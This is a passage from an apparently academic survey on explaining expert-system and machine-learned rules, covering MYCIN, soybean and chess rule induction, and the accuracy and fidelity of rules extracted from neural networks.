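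MYCIN's builders heard experts' reasons while collecting the rules. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, asking experts to tell everything they knew was useless, so the builders discussed difficult patients with them and encouraged them to justify their decisions. The later formal evaluations tested the program's overall performance, and good overall performance does not show that every rule is right.

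Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* explains that the weight of a causal rule generally combined the probability of a diagnosis with how important it was to consider that diagnosis when choosing treatment. Nobody could therefore have checked a weight of 0.8 just by counting patients. If a learned rule has the figure 0.8 because its prediction was right for 80 of 100 people, anyone with the data can check it.

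### Keeping the reasons while writing the program

William Swartout tried to keep the reasons behind the rules from being lost with XPLAIN, a system that writes an expert system's program automatically. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) describes how it works. A developer first supplies a domain model of facts and causal relations, and a set of domain principles, which are general methods. Each principle has a goal, a rationale that links it to the domain model, and a prototype of the steps to take. XPLAIN's program writer starts with the overall goal and divides it into ever more specific subgoals until it reaches steps the computer can carry out. The finished system uses a record of this process to explain its behaviour.

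Tetracycline illustrates this approach, though the example is not Swartout's. The domain model would include the facts that the drug settles in growing bones and that this discolours the teeth. A domain principle would be to avoid giving a drug to any group of patients it harms. The program writer would produce the tetracycline rule from these, and the system could later cite both the principle and the causal facts. If the domain model is correct, the system's explanation of why the rule exists would also explain why it is true.

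A decision-tree algorithm can keep an equally complete record of how it arrived at Rule B, listing every split it evaluated and the errors each would have left. But this record contains counts of cases, whereas XPLAIN's contains links to causes. XPLAIN can provide those links only because somebody wrote the causes down beforehand, which few developers did. Clancey compared six other systems, including his own NEOMYCIN, and found that none represented support knowledge.

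One kind of learning does start from written reasons. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, describes explanation-based generalization, in which a system first uses rules it already has to prove a conclusion about one example. It then puts variables in place of the details the proof did not need and stores the result as a new rule. From a proof that five-year-old Anna should not take tetracycline, it could learn a rule for all children whose bones are still growing. The proof justifies the new rule, but if the system stores only the rule, it lacks a justification, just as MYCIN's rules do. Rules A to C have no such proof, because the algorithm started from records and had no medical knowledge.

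Wick and Thompson took a different approach, called reconstructive explanation. A separate program with its own knowledge of the subject builds an explanation for the user, which may reorganise the original reasoning or add to it. Such a program could explain Rule B by saying that infections often cause fever and that people catch them through contact. This explanation is medically sensible and probably more helpful than a list of splits, but the algorithm didn't use it to choose the rule. The program could give the same explanation for a threshold of 37.3. Users who believe the explanation is where the rule came from will think that somebody considered the medicine before the system adopted the threshold.

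### The evidence behind a learned rule

A learned rule has no author, but the developer can record how it was learned and test how well it works. The table shows what this would involve for Rule B.

| Information | For Rule B | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training cases | Records 5, 6 and 7, all positive | Why does the rule exist? |
| Choices of the algorithm | Temperature first, with the threshold midway between 37.1 and 37.9 | Why does it have this form? |
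| Provenance of the data | Who took the tests, where and when | Why does the rule exist, and to whom might it apply? |
| Errors on new cases | None tested yet | Does the rule hold beyond the training cases? |

None of this explains why the rule is true of the world. Measuring the rule's errors on new cases comes closest, because it can show that the rule holds for people outside the training records, but it doesn't show why. The training records can't replace this test, because the algorithm fitted the rule to them.

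The strength of the evidence depends on the number of new cases. Suppose Rule B is right about three new people out of three. A rule with an error rate of 63 per cent would do this 5 per cent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so the result is weak evidence that the rule is accurate. For 300 correct predictions in a row, the error rate that gives the same 5 per cent chance is about 1 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the dialogue states only that "this rule has never been wrong", the user can't distinguish these two cases.

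*Major Lessons from This Work* lists several kinds of association that look alike when written as if-then rules. Some are coincidences, as when a hospital happens to have seen proportionally more E. coli infections in left-handed people. Some are correlations, such as the one between crowded living conditions and outbreaks of one form of meningitis. Others are causal, as when the drug streptomycin causes deafness. New cases can help to identify the coincidences, because a chance association will usually disappear among new patients. They are less help in telling a correlation from a cause, since both may continue to predict well. Clancey, following Szolovits, also distinguishes causal rules by how well scientists understand the link, from a bare empirical association to a well-modelled mechanism. The record behind Rule B supports only an association, even if a causal mechanism does in fact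 produce it.

Provenance matters because both chance and correlation depend on where the data came from. Southwick describes Joe, a system by Wick and Slagle that recorded the author and time of each data entry so that it could answer "who?" and "when?". From similar records for a learned rule, a user could learn, for example, that all the training cases came from one hospital in one winter. That would be a good reason to doubt the rule, even without an alternative to put in its place.

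### When reasons and records disagree

A rule can be useful even when the plausible reason given for it is wrong. Medical students long learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Clancey reports that biological research has since discredited this explanation, although it still works as a memory aid. Someone who judged the rule by its explanation would now have to reject it, even though patient records would have supported it all along.

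A learned rule with an excellent record can fail when circumstances change. Clancey describes a form of meningitis that people normally caught in California's San Joaquin Valley. One year, unusual winds carried the organisms to the San Francisco Bay Area, and people caught it there. Suppose an algorithm had learned from earlier patients to consider this disease only in people who had visited the valley. Its rule might have worked very well until then, but it would have missed the new patients. A doctor who knew that the organisms travel through the air could work out how people had caught the disease without visiting the valley.

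Clancey later became more cautious about what an author's reason can establish. Clancey (1993) calls such reasons design rationales, which help later readers understand why somebody wrote a rule and how to improve it, but do not prove the rule correct. On this view, the author's reason and the training record both answer the question "why does this rule exist?". But the author's reason usually contains a claim about the world, such as the effect of tetracycline on teeth, which others can check separately from the rule. With a training record, they can check only whether the pattern appears again in other cases.

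A developer could ask a doctor to add such a claim to Rule B after training. The dialogue would then need to attribute the claim to the doctor, because the algorithm selected the rule without it. It would also need to handle cases where the doctor has no explanation, which Clancey often found even with rules that doctors followed themselves.

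## Comparisons of hand-written and learned rules for the same task

Clancey studied MYCIN's hand-written rules but had no learned rules for the same patients to compare them with. Other researchers built both kinds of rules for the same task, most famously diagnosing soybean diseases. The learned rules were usually more accurate. How easy they were to read depended on their form and on the concepts experts had supplied before learning began.

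### Two rule bases for soybean diseases

The best-known comparison is a 1980 study by Ryszard Michalski, of the University of Illinois, and R. L. Chilausky. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (1983), by Michalski, Davis and colleagues, describes PLANT/ds, a program that uses both kinds of rules. It diagnoses 17 diseases from 41 attributes that a grower can easily observe, such as the condition of the leaves or the time of year. The researchers wrote one set of rules from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they made their diagnoses, and a program learned the other set from a few hundred diagnoses that plant pathologists had made.

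The hand-written rule for powdery mildew has three main conditions: it is August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and mildew grows on their upper surface. Its two supporting conditions are low rainfall and a normal or higher temperature. PLANT/ds averages the condition scores within each group, then gives the main group a weight of 0.8 and the supporting group 0.2. A plant that meets all the main conditions and one supporting condition scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The program lists the disease with the highest score first, followed by close competitors.

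The induced rule for purple seed stain has two alternatives. One has eight conditions, including a purple discoloration of the seeds. The other has three: normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size. It leaves out the discoloration, presumably because these three signs were enough to tell the disease from the others in the training examples. A user who asked "why purple seed stain?" and got the shorter alternative would learn what separated the disease from the others in the data, but not what it looks like.

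Michalski and colleagues report these results for 340 cases:

| | Hand-written rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct diagnosis listed, first or as an alternative | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis given | 2.1% | 0% |
| Diagnoses listed per case | 2.90 | 2.64 |

With the hand-written rules, the right disease was nearly always on the list but often not ranked first. The researchers tested scoring methods and used the best one for each rule base, so the gap isn't due to a method that suited only the induced rules.

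An earlier version of the study shows how an expert reacted to the learned rules. According to Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen helped write rules that were right in 83 per cent of 376 new cases. Rules learned from 307 other cases got only one of the 376 wrong. Jacobsen then worked hard on his own rules and raised their accuracy to 93 per cent, but eventually adopted the learned rules as his reference material.

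This result is encouraging for explanation dialogues because an expert found learned rules good enough to use outside the computer. But Jacobsen could compare them with his own rules, which a grower consulting PLANT/ds could not do. The comparison also scored only the diagnoses, so it doesn't show whether a grower could have found a mistake by asking "why?".

Ben-David and Mandel (1995) point out in *Classification Accuracy* that the learning program in the 1980 study used prior knowledge from experts as well as examples. The study therefore compared rules based on both expert knowledge and examples with rules based on expert knowledge alone.

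### A disagreement about rainfall

For one disease, phyllosticta leaf spot, the hand-written rule requires normal or higher rainfall, but the induced rule requires normal or lower rainfall. Marion Edwards noticed this contradiction when she reanalysed the soybean data in 1991. Bloedorn (1992), in *Soybean data explanation*, passed her notes on to the archive that distributed the data.

Edwards checked two files. In the archived file, rainfall was low in four cases of the disease and normal in six, which agrees with the induced rule. In a file from Michalski, rainfall was normal in nine cases and high in eight, which agrees with the hand-written rule. She could not determine which was correct. An explanation dialogue between the two rule bases could show that their rules differ, but a user would need to know the history of both files to learn more than that.

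The archived file also contained 144 records in which the stem was normal but had lodged (the plant had fallen over). Edwards concluded that someone had probably swapped the codes for "yes" and "no". The hand-written rules also had problems. One required low rainfall for a root disease, although rainfall was high in all ten archived cases.

Edwards could not reproduce the published results for the hand-written rules and suspected that the archived data were not the original. Mooney (1990), in *why various soybean databases*, believed they were the original, although the file covers 19 diseases and the 1980 paper covers only 15. These doubts make the exact scores less certain and show that a learned rule can reproduce a coding error in its data that no reader of the rule would suspect.

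### Correct rules that chess experts could not read

Donald Michie, who led a machine-intelligence laboratory in Edinburgh, wanted computers to learn rules from examples because experts were bad at stating them. His laboratory's tests indicated that the more complex a skill is, the less of it an expert can put into words. Experts usually train apprentices by showing them well-chosen examples rather than reciting rules, and Michie proposed to teach computers the same way.

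He also held that the resulting rules must suit the people who use them. He defined an expert system as one that gives both advice and explanations, so a program that decides well but cannot explain its decisions in terms an expert can relate to does not qualify. An expert should be able to understand the learned rules and check them mentally. If not, the expert can edit them directly or supply further examples, and the program learns the rules again.

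Chess endgames were a good test because a computer can work out the correct result of every position when only a few pieces remain. Ross Quinlan applied his decision-tree algorithm, ID3, to such endgames. Gaines's *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs* quotes Quinlan's account of one tree that ID3 learned from a complete set of positions. The tree was absolutely correct and efficient, but chess experts could not understand it. Michie called it "a total blackout", without even occasional glimmers of sense. He and Quinlan agreed that such a tree does not count as knowledge.

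An explanation dialogue could run on this tree, and its answers would be true of both the system and chess, but they would not help a player judge a decision.

### Experts divide the problem

Alen Shapiro, a doctoral student in Edinburgh, tried to make learned rules readable by changing what the algorithm had to learn. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, developed a method with three main steps:

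1. A chess expert divides the problem into small sub-problems and gives each one a name.
2. For each sub-problem, the expert chooses a few attributes that matter.
3. ID3 learns a separate decision tree for each sub-problem, and the answer to one can serve as a condition in another.

Shapiro tested structured induction on two chess endgames. In the harder one, White has a king and a pawn one move from becoming a queen, and Black has a king and a rook. White moves first, and the program has to decide whether White can win. White can win 129,825 of the 209,718 legal positions. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish chess champion, supplied examples.

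Gaines describes the solution as nine decision trees with 122 nodes in all. Shapiro required each sub-problem to have fewer than seven attributes and each attribute to need less than a screenful of program code. The top tree uses concepts such as a "good delayed skewer threat", and another tree determines whether there is such a threat. (A skewer attacks a piece that has to move away and expose another piece behind it.)

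These names serve as intermediate concepts, so a dialogue can proceed in steps. Simplified, a proof tree for one position might look like this:

```
White cannot win
 ├── White cannot safely capture the rook
 └── Black has a good delayed skewer threat
      └── the kings form a special opposition pattern
```

A player who accepts the point about the rook can ask about the skewer alone. Shapiro and Michie later built an explanation facility on rules of this kind. The rules are still learned, since ID3 chose the conditions in every tree, but an expert decided which concept each tree tests for. A user who doubts whether "delayed skewer threat" is a sensible concept can therefore ask the expert.

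Structured induction brings back some of the work that learning from examples was meant to avoid, because the expert has to explain how the problem divides into parts, though not how to solve each one. Shapiro compared experts to a specialist whom a chemical company pays to interpret measurements, not to explain how the specialist reaches the interpretations. Naming the parts of a problem is easier than explaining how one solves it, but it still requires an expert who can reflect on the subject.

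### How much the experts' division contributed

In 1995, Brian Gaines reconstructed Shapiro's solution to find out whether dividing the problem into sub-problems was necessary. His program, Induct, learns a default conclusion and its exceptions, which may have exceptions of their own. In a simpler endgame with 647 cases, for example, the default "the game is safe" covers 613 cases, and the exceptions cover the other 34. Gaines represents such rules as a graph in which several paths can share a condition that would have to be repeated in a tree.

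He first applied Induct to each of Shapiro's nine sub-problems, then removed the sub-problems' names and joined the results into a single graph. He also used Induct to learn a second graph directly from the 3,196 different combinations of attributes, without any information about how the experts had divided the problem. The two graphs were very similar. Their upper levels were largely the same, and the main differences concerned 53 rare cases.

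Gaines concluded that the experts' knowledge lay mainly in the attributes and less in the division. Induct's input was 36 attributes chosen by experts, not the positions of the pieces, and these attributes already expressed concepts such as a skewer or a king in check. Gaines notes that the second experiment still used the expert's knowledge, although the expert took no part in it.

The division into sub-problems, however, matters more for a dialogue than this comparison suggests. Gaines compared the graphs after removing the names of the sub-problems, and the directly learned graph never had them. With either graph, a player could not ask why there was a "good delayed skewer threat" and get a separate answer. The system would have to give all the conditions at once, as it does with flat rules, unless somebody identified and named the groups of conditions.

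Two solutions that are always correct can also reach the same conclusion for different reasons. The solution based on the experts' division includes stalemate as a reason why White can't win, which applies to 47 of the 3,196 combinations. The directly learned graph does not use the stalemate attribute, so stalemate cannot appear in its explanations. In 45 of the 47 combinations, another condition already leads to the same result, and a different rule covers the other two.

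The form of the rules matters as well as the attributes. Gaines mentions that Stephen Muggleton also reconstructed Shapiro's work, using a program that divided the problem into 13 sub-problems with 553 rules. That solution was at least ten times as large as either of Gaines's graphs. Gaines judged his own graphs comprehensible but said that chess experts still needed to examine the exceptions, so the study does not show how well players would understand the graphs.

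An attribute defined by an expert could also help outside chess, as in the earlier Covid example. If a doctor defines "fever" before learning starts, the algorithm can learn "fever and contact predict a positive test" instead of a rule about 37.5 degrees. A user who asks why 38.4 counts as a fever can then get the doctor's definition.

### Whether induced rules capture expertise

Around 1986, *The Knowledge Engineering Review* published a dispute about what induced rules represent. In *Capturing expertise by rule induction*, Bloomfield asked whether induced rules are the expert's own rules of thumb or only account for the expert's decisions. An expert may find a rule plausible without having used it, and a plausible rule may be invalid. Bloomfield also doubted that experts who cannot explain their decisions can choose an adequate set of examples.

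He illustrated the problem with Expert-Ease, a commercial program that grows decision trees. He gave it ten points, each marked as on or off the line Y = X. The obvious rule is that a point is on the line if its two coordinates are equal. Expert-Ease instead tested each coordinate against fixed limits, which divided the plane into rectangles. Its tree classified the ten points, but whether a new point such as (4, 4) counts as on the line depends on which rectangle it falls into. A user who asked why (3, 3) is on the line would be shown a set of limits, with no mention that the coordinates are equal.

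Bratko and Michie, in *Some comments on rule induction*, replied that no rule can go beyond the language in which people describe the problem. If a developer adds an attribute that is true when X equals Y, the program can find the obvious rule. The same limit applies to hand-written rules. As for the examples, they called it "a regular empirical finding" that experts can supply good ones, and they cited the soybean scores of 83 and 99 per cent. (Michie declared that he was a director of the company that sold Expert-Ease.)

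They are right about language, but they concede much of Bloomfield's point, because somebody has to recognise that equality matters before the program can use it. The soybean scores are also an incomplete answer. They show that the learned rules reached the right diagnoses, but Jacobsen may have reasoned differently.

In his rejoinder, *More comments on rule induction*, Bloomfield argued that hand-written rules have a firmer basis because an interviewer can press the expert to justify each one, so the rules can include causal knowledge. In his example of what happens without such questions, two training cases have identical attributes but different outcomes. A developer can add any attribute that distinguishes them, and the program will accept it. The contradiction disappears, but nobody has shown that the new attribute is relevant. To show that, the expert would have to give reasons, which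 is the slow work that rule induction was supposed to replace.

This argument assumes that experts can answer the interviewer. Clancey found that MYCIN's doctors often could not, and people may also describe their own decisions incorrectly. Ben-David and Mandel tested how well people describe their decisions by asking business students to grade 100 imaginary lecturers based on four attributes, such as teaching method and attitude towards students. The students then wrote if-then rules to explain their grades. For each student, the researchers trained several learning programs on 70 per cent of the grades and compared the programs' predictions for the remaining grades with those of the student's own rules.

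The students' rules had a mean squared error of 1.27, or about one step on the five-step grading scale. A program that learned from stored examples had an error of 0.55, and a neural network had an error of 0.32. For all 14 students, the network predicted the grades better than the student's own rules did. The rules were also less consistent than the grades, because they more often gave a lecturer a lower grade than another lecturer who was no better on any attribute.

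These students had no special expertise, and they did not revise their first attempt at the rules. Only 14 of the 60 who heard the instructions completed both parts to their own satisfaction. Jacobsen's improvement from 83 to 93 per cent suggests that more time would have helped. Still, the experiment weakens the idea that a hand-written rule reveals how its author decides. An author's answer to "why?" may be sincere and still fit the author's decisions worse than a learned rule does.

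Bloomfield's most useful proposal for explanation dialogues is to use rule induction only for subjects where deeper knowledge can support a plausible rule with more substantial arguments. Chess meets this criterion, one of several he suggests for choosing a subject, because a player can work through the moves that follow a skewer.

### What doctors noticed in learned rules

Doctors who know the subject can recognise a learned rule as dangerous even when it fits the data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier project that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One program learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment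 was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Using the rule to send patients with asthma home would have denied them that treatment.

The researchers also had a neural network that was more accurate than the models people could read, but they decided not to use it on patients. It had learned from the same data, so it had probably picked up the same pattern, and they feared it contained other mistakes nobody could see.

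Testing the asthma rule on new patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, since those patients would have received intensive care too. A dialogue might have exposed it, because a doctor who asked why a patient was rated low risk would have been told that the patient had asthma, and would have objected. But the doctor would have had to ask about a patient with asthma, whereas someone who reads the whole rule base will find the rule anyway. The system also could not have explained the pattern from the rule alone, because the pattern came from how hospitals treated these patients.

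Developers can prevent some objectionable rules by restricting what the algorithm may learn. *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, 2001) examines restrictions on whether an attribute may count for or against a conclusion. In screening for dementia, for instance, a poor result on a memory test may count only towards dementia. The researchers generated rules with and without such restrictions and asked medical experts how willing they would be to use the rules. On average, the experts preferred the restricted rules, which were at least as accurate as the others.

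The experts rated how willing they were to use the rules, which doesn't show whether a rule is wrong. Allowing asthma only to raise the risk would have kept the asthma rule out of the rule base, and doctors would probably have found the remaining rules more acceptable. But the records would still have reflected the effect of intensive care, and the doctors would have lost the odd rule that drew their attention to it.

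## Measurements of rules extracted from neural networks

The learned rules in the soybean and chess comparisons made the decisions themselves, but rules extracted from a neural network also have to match the network. The best published rule sets give the same answer as the network in about 95 per cent of cases, but often need dozens or hundreds of rules to do so. Even rules that match a network in 99 per cent of cases can be wrong about what its answers depend on.

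### From the output layer back to the input

Xu planned to use REM to extract rules for a future dialogue. Shams, Dimanov and colleagues, in *REM*, published the method in 2021 for breast cancer research. The simple approach described earlier, growing a decision tree from a network's predictions, ignores everything inside the network. REM also uses the values of the hidden units, which lie in layers between the input and the output. It works backwards:

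1. REM starts with a rule that gives an answer if the output unit for that answer is above a threshold.
2. It grows a decision tree that predicts from the last hidden layer whether this condition holds. The paths become rules such as "if unit 4 is above 0.6 and unit 9 is 0.2 or lower, the test will be positive".
3. It grows further trees to predict each of these conditions from the layer before, and substitutes the resulting rules for the conditions.
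4. It repeats this until only input features remain. Along the way it deletes redundant conditions and impossible rules, such as one that requires an age both above 65 and below 46.

Suppose an imaginary network has one hidden layer, and REM finds these rules for the two units:

```
unit 4 above 0.6:    temperature above 37.8
                     OR temperature above 37.2 and a cough
unit 9 at most 0.2:  contact with an infected person
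                     OR an infected household member
```

Each unit's condition can hold in two ways, so the substitution produces 2 × 2 = 4 rules. One of them predicts a positive test for a temperature above 37.2, a cough and contact. If a rule had five conditions and each could hold in four ways, the substitution would produce 4⁵ = 1,024 rules, and substitution at the next layer would multiply that number again. In the worst case, the computation REM requires grows exponentially with the number of layers.

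*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduces a successor, ECLAIRE, that avoids this multiplication. ECLAIRE learns rules that go directly from each hidden layer to the network's answer. It then replaces all of a rule's conditions at once by growing a single tree that predicts from the input whether they all hold. In the example, that tree would predict whether unit 4 is above 0.6 and unit 9 is at most 0.2. Finally, ECLAIRE combines the rules from all the layers into one set.

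### Hidden conditions and votes

"Unit 4 is above 0.6" works like an intermediate concept, but it has no name, and both methods remove it, so the finished rules have no intermediate steps. A developer could keep REM's intermediate rules and let the user ask why unit 4 is above 0.6. The user would learn that the temperature was above 37.8, but would have no way to judge whether unit 4 should matter.

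Shams and colleagues sketch a better source of intermediate concepts. In their hypothetical example, extracted rules predict from gene measurements whether a tumour is ER-positive, meaning that its cells have oestrogen receptors. Rules based on medical guidelines then combine this result with facts such as the tumour's grade to determine the cancer's stage. A doctor could ask why the system chose that stage, get the guideline rule, and then ask why the tumour is ER-positive. ER-positive status has a name because doctors already record it and the network learned to predict it.

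REM's final decision also complicates the dialogue. REM counts the satisfied rules for each answer and chooses the answer with the most. For one made-up patient, Shams and colleagues list four satisfied rules for ductal cancer, the most common type of breast cancer. All four require a minimum activity of the gene CDH1, but the minimum is 0.25 in one rule, 0.32 in two and 0.4 in the last. Each rule also has conditions on other genes.

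The dialogue by Xu and colleagues cannot express a vote, so it does not fit the output of the extraction method Xu chose unless a developer changes one of them. ECLAIRE also uses a vote. If no rule applies, it gives a default answer, and the system has no rule to cite.

### Accuracy, fidelity and size in 2021

Shams and colleagues tested REM on METABRIC, a dataset of 1,980 breast cancer patients. One network predicted ER status from the activity of 1,000 genes with 95.7 per cent accuracy. The extracted rules had an accuracy of 92.1 per cent and a fidelity of 92.6 per cent. A typical rule set contained 103 rules with about five conditions each.

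A second network distinguished ductal from lobular cancer with 88.2 per cent accuracy. The rules extracted from it were 88.6 per cent accurate and had a fidelity of 88.4 per cent. Because 1,547 of the 1,694 patients had ductal cancer, always predicting ductal cancer would have been right for 91.3 per cent of them, more often than either the network or its rules.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested ECLAIRE on both METABRIC tasks and four others. XOR is an artificial task, MAGIC and MiniBooNE come from particle physics, and in Letters the network must recognise the 26 letters of the alphabet. The last two columns show the results of simply growing a tree from the network's predictions.

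| Task | Network accuracy | ECLAIRE accuracy | ECLAIRE fidelity | ECLAIRE rules | Conditions per rule | Simple tree fidelity | Simple tree rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 96.6% | 91.8% | 91.4% | 87 | 3.0 | 53.0% | 1 |
| ER status | 97.9% | 94.1% | 94.7% | 48 | 2.8 | 93.0% | 22 |
| Ductal or lobular | 91.2% | 88.9% | 89.4% | 30 | 2.5 | 89.3% | 13 |
| MAGIC | 86.3% | 84.6% | 87.4% | 396 | 3.8 | 85.4% | 58 |
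| MiniBooNE | 97.9% | 91.4% | 94.6% | 1,485 | 5.8 | 94.1% | 151 |
| Letters | 95.0% | 55.7% | 55.7% | 1,219 | 5.4 | 60.3% | 468 |

(The network accuracy printed for MiniBooNE must be a mistake. The rules are right in 91.4 per cent of cases and differ from the network in 5.4 per cent, so the network can be right in at most 96.8 per cent.)

The researchers tried several settings for each task, and these are the best results. ECLAIRE clearly improved on REM, whose rule sets for ER status averaged 1,573 rules in this comparison. But the simple tree came within about two percentage points of ECLAIRE's fidelity on four tasks, with far fewer rules, and did better on Letters. For MiniBooNE, ECLAIRE needed almost ten times as many rules to gain half a percentage point. The tree failed completely only on XOR, where it found no usable rule. A developer building a dialogue should therefore try the simple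 tree first.

### What 95 per cent fidelity leaves out

If extracted rules have a fidelity of 95 per cent, they fail to match 500 of every 10,000 decisions by the network. At ECLAIRE's best fidelity, 94.7 per cent for ER status, the number would be 530. At the fidelity REM achieved on the same task in its original study, it would be 740.

Average fidelity also doesn't show which decisions the rules and the network disagree on. Suppose a network predicts lobular cancer for 500 of 10,000 patients and ductal cancer for the rest, while the extracted rules always predict ductal cancer. The rules' fidelity is 95 per cent, but they contradict every lobular prediction. Developers should therefore report fidelity separately for each answer, especially the rare ones.

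Xu's plan to take the advice from the rules would avoid these mismatches but cause more errors. For ER status, replacing the network with REM's rules would raise the number of errors from 430 to 790 in 10,000.

### Pruning the rules

Results from later studies are hard to compare with these figures. In *Symbols and Neurons* (July 2026), Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano reviewed 273 studies that combine deep learning with symbols such as rules, 79 of them about extraction. They found that researchers evaluated their methods in many different ways and seldom tested them with people.

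Also in July 2026, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie observed in *From MLPs to Logic* that extracted rule sets are typically large and redundant, and they looked for rules to remove. They used the 569-case Wisconsin Breast Cancer data to train a network to tell benign from malignant breast tumours. They then extracted 14 rules from a decision tree that imitated the network. The network was right in 94 per cent of the test cases and the rules in 89 per cent.

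They then removed each rule, each pair of rules and each group of three in turn, which took 469 experiments. Without Rule 3, accuracy fell to 36 per cent. Removing any one of eight other rules made no real difference, and removing Rule 5, 7 or 14 slightly improved the result. With all three removed, the remaining 11 rules reached 92 per cent.

The improvements come from very few patients. The printed accuracies are consistent with a test set of 171 cases, 30 per cent of the data. If the test set was that size, removing Rule 14 alone corrected one diagnosis, removing Rule 5 alone corrected two, and removing Rule 7 alone corrected three. Choosing the best of 469 variants on the same cases would also inflate the final accuracy.

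The conflicts between rules may have arisen during translation. Rules 13 and 14 have one condition each, on different measurements. They cannot both be complete paths through one tree, because every path starts with the same test. The extraction program probably produced an ordered list. If the next program ignored that order, some rules would apply to patients they were not meant for.

Alsowail and colleagues also ranked the rules by their Shapley values, a measure from game theory of how much each rule adds, on average, to different combinations of the others. The top four rules alone were 92 per cent accurate. For a second data set, on diabetes, they reduced 31 rules to eight, which were 73 per cent accurate, compared with 77 per cent for the network.

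Four or eight rules are few enough for a user to read before asking any questions. But Alsowail and colleagues give no fidelity for the pruned rules, and it can't be worked out from accuracy. In the diabetes task, the network is wrong in 23 per cent of cases and the rules in 27 per cent. Fidelity could be anywhere from 50 per cent, if they are never wrong about the same person, to 96 per cent, if their mistakes overlap as much as possible. The pruned rules may be a reasonable replacement for the network, but these figures don't show whether they explain it.

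### High accuracy without the right conditions

To find out whether a network has learned the right rules, researchers need a task whose rules they already know. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, used artificial legal cases, including a fictional welfare benefit that Bench-Capon had devised for a study in 1993. It pays the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital if the applicant meets six conditions:

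- They are of pension age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
- They have paid at least four of their last five contributions.
- They are the patient's spouse.
- They are not absent from the UK.
- They have less than £3,000 in capital.
- They live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

The researchers trained networks on 2,400 invented applicants, half of them eligible. The networks were about 99 per cent accurate on new applicants generated in the same way. They were then tested on applicants who met every condition except possibly one. When only the distance condition could fail, accuracy was 50 per cent, no better than guessing. When only the age condition could fail, it was between 50 and 53 per cent.

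The networks could ignore these conditions because ineligible applicants in the ordinary data failed about four conditions on average. Checking only four of the six was enough to classify almost 99 per cent of applicants correctly.

Suppose a developer used the official six conditions to explain such a network. These conditions define the right answer, so their fidelity equals the network's accuracy, about 99 per cent. For an eligible 70-year-old woman, the dialogue would include her age among the reasons for the decision, yet the network would probably have given the same answer if she had been 40. Rules can match almost all of a network's outputs and still include conditions that the network hardly uses.

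A dialogue based on faithful rules could also help here. An official who knows the regulation could ask "why eligible?", receive a rule without the distance condition and notice the omission. A single case might reveal an error that thousands of ordinary test cases had not. But the extraction algorithm would need data on unusual applicants too, because the correct rule with six conditions and a wrong one with four give nearly the same answers on ordinary applicants.

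More data of the same kind helped only a little. With 50,000 applicants, the networks' overall accuracy rose to 99.8 per cent, but they were right in only 60 to 67 per cent of the cases that tested age or distance. They did much better when every ineligible applicant in the training data failed exactly one condition. After training on 50,000 of these cases, the simplest network was right in 98.5 per cent of the age tests and 97.2 per cent of the distance tests. But the researchers could construct such data only because they already knew the conditions, which a hospital trying to learn unknown rules from its records would not.

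Steging and colleagues found a similar problem with real law. Under Dutch tort law, a person must repair damage only if several conditions hold, including that the wrongful act is imputable to that person. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on about 35 per cent of them were right in roughly 96 to 98 per cent of all cases. But when only imputability was missing, the most complex networks wrongly predicted a duty to repair 87.5 per cent of the time. The accuracies reported for these tests imply a lower figure, between about half and three quarters, but even at that rate the networks often failed to apply the condition.

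These experiments tested networks, and the XOR task in the table above tests extracted rules in the same way. Each case is ten numbers between 0 and 1, and the answer is "yes" if exactly one of the first two is above 0.5. Four rules with two conditions each would state this completely, but ECLAIRE produced 87. Its rules rarely included the eight irrelevant numbers, so a user who asked "why?" would usually hear about the two that mattered. REM's rules often included irrelevant numbers, and the user could not have told from the rules which ones mattered.

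### Different rules after retraining

Shams and colleagues trained and tested each network five times, testing on a different fifth of the patients each time, so any two networks shared three quarters of their training patients. Even so, the extracted rule sets for ductal and lobular cancer contained 6, 18, 137, 155 and 240 rules. The smallest and largest sets were almost equally accurate, at 88.5 and 88.8 per cent. Rules averaged about two conditions in the smallest set and between six and seven in the largest.

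A user who asked "why ductal?" could therefore get a short answer from one version of the system and a long one from another, even though the two were equally accurate overall. Shams and colleagues suspected that some networks were easier to interpret than others. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attributed the variation to the extraction method instead. Small changes in the data can considerably change a decision tree, and REM multiplies the differences each time it substitutes one set of rules into another.

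Their results support this explanation. When both methods predicted ER status from the same kind of network, ECLAIRE extracted a mean of 48 rules with a standard deviation of 15, while REM extracted a mean of 1,573 with a standard deviation of 2,936. A dialogue designer would want to know how often the same patient gets the same reason after retraining. These figures don't measure that, because the rules can change even if their number stays stable.

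The choice of pruning method also affects which rules remain. Alsowail and colleagues pruned their 14 tumour rules in three ways: by testing removals, by scoring the features in each rule, and by Shapley values. The three methods kept 11, five and four rules, with accuracies of 92, 90 and 92 per cent. Only Rules 3 and 13 were kept by all three. For a patient covered by other rules, the answer to "why?" could depend on which pruning method the developer chose.

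If the rules make the decision, the answer is still true of the version that made the decision. But the next version may give the patient a different reason, even if the prediction stays the same. Developers should keep every version they have used, so the system can answer later questions about a decision from the rules that produced it.

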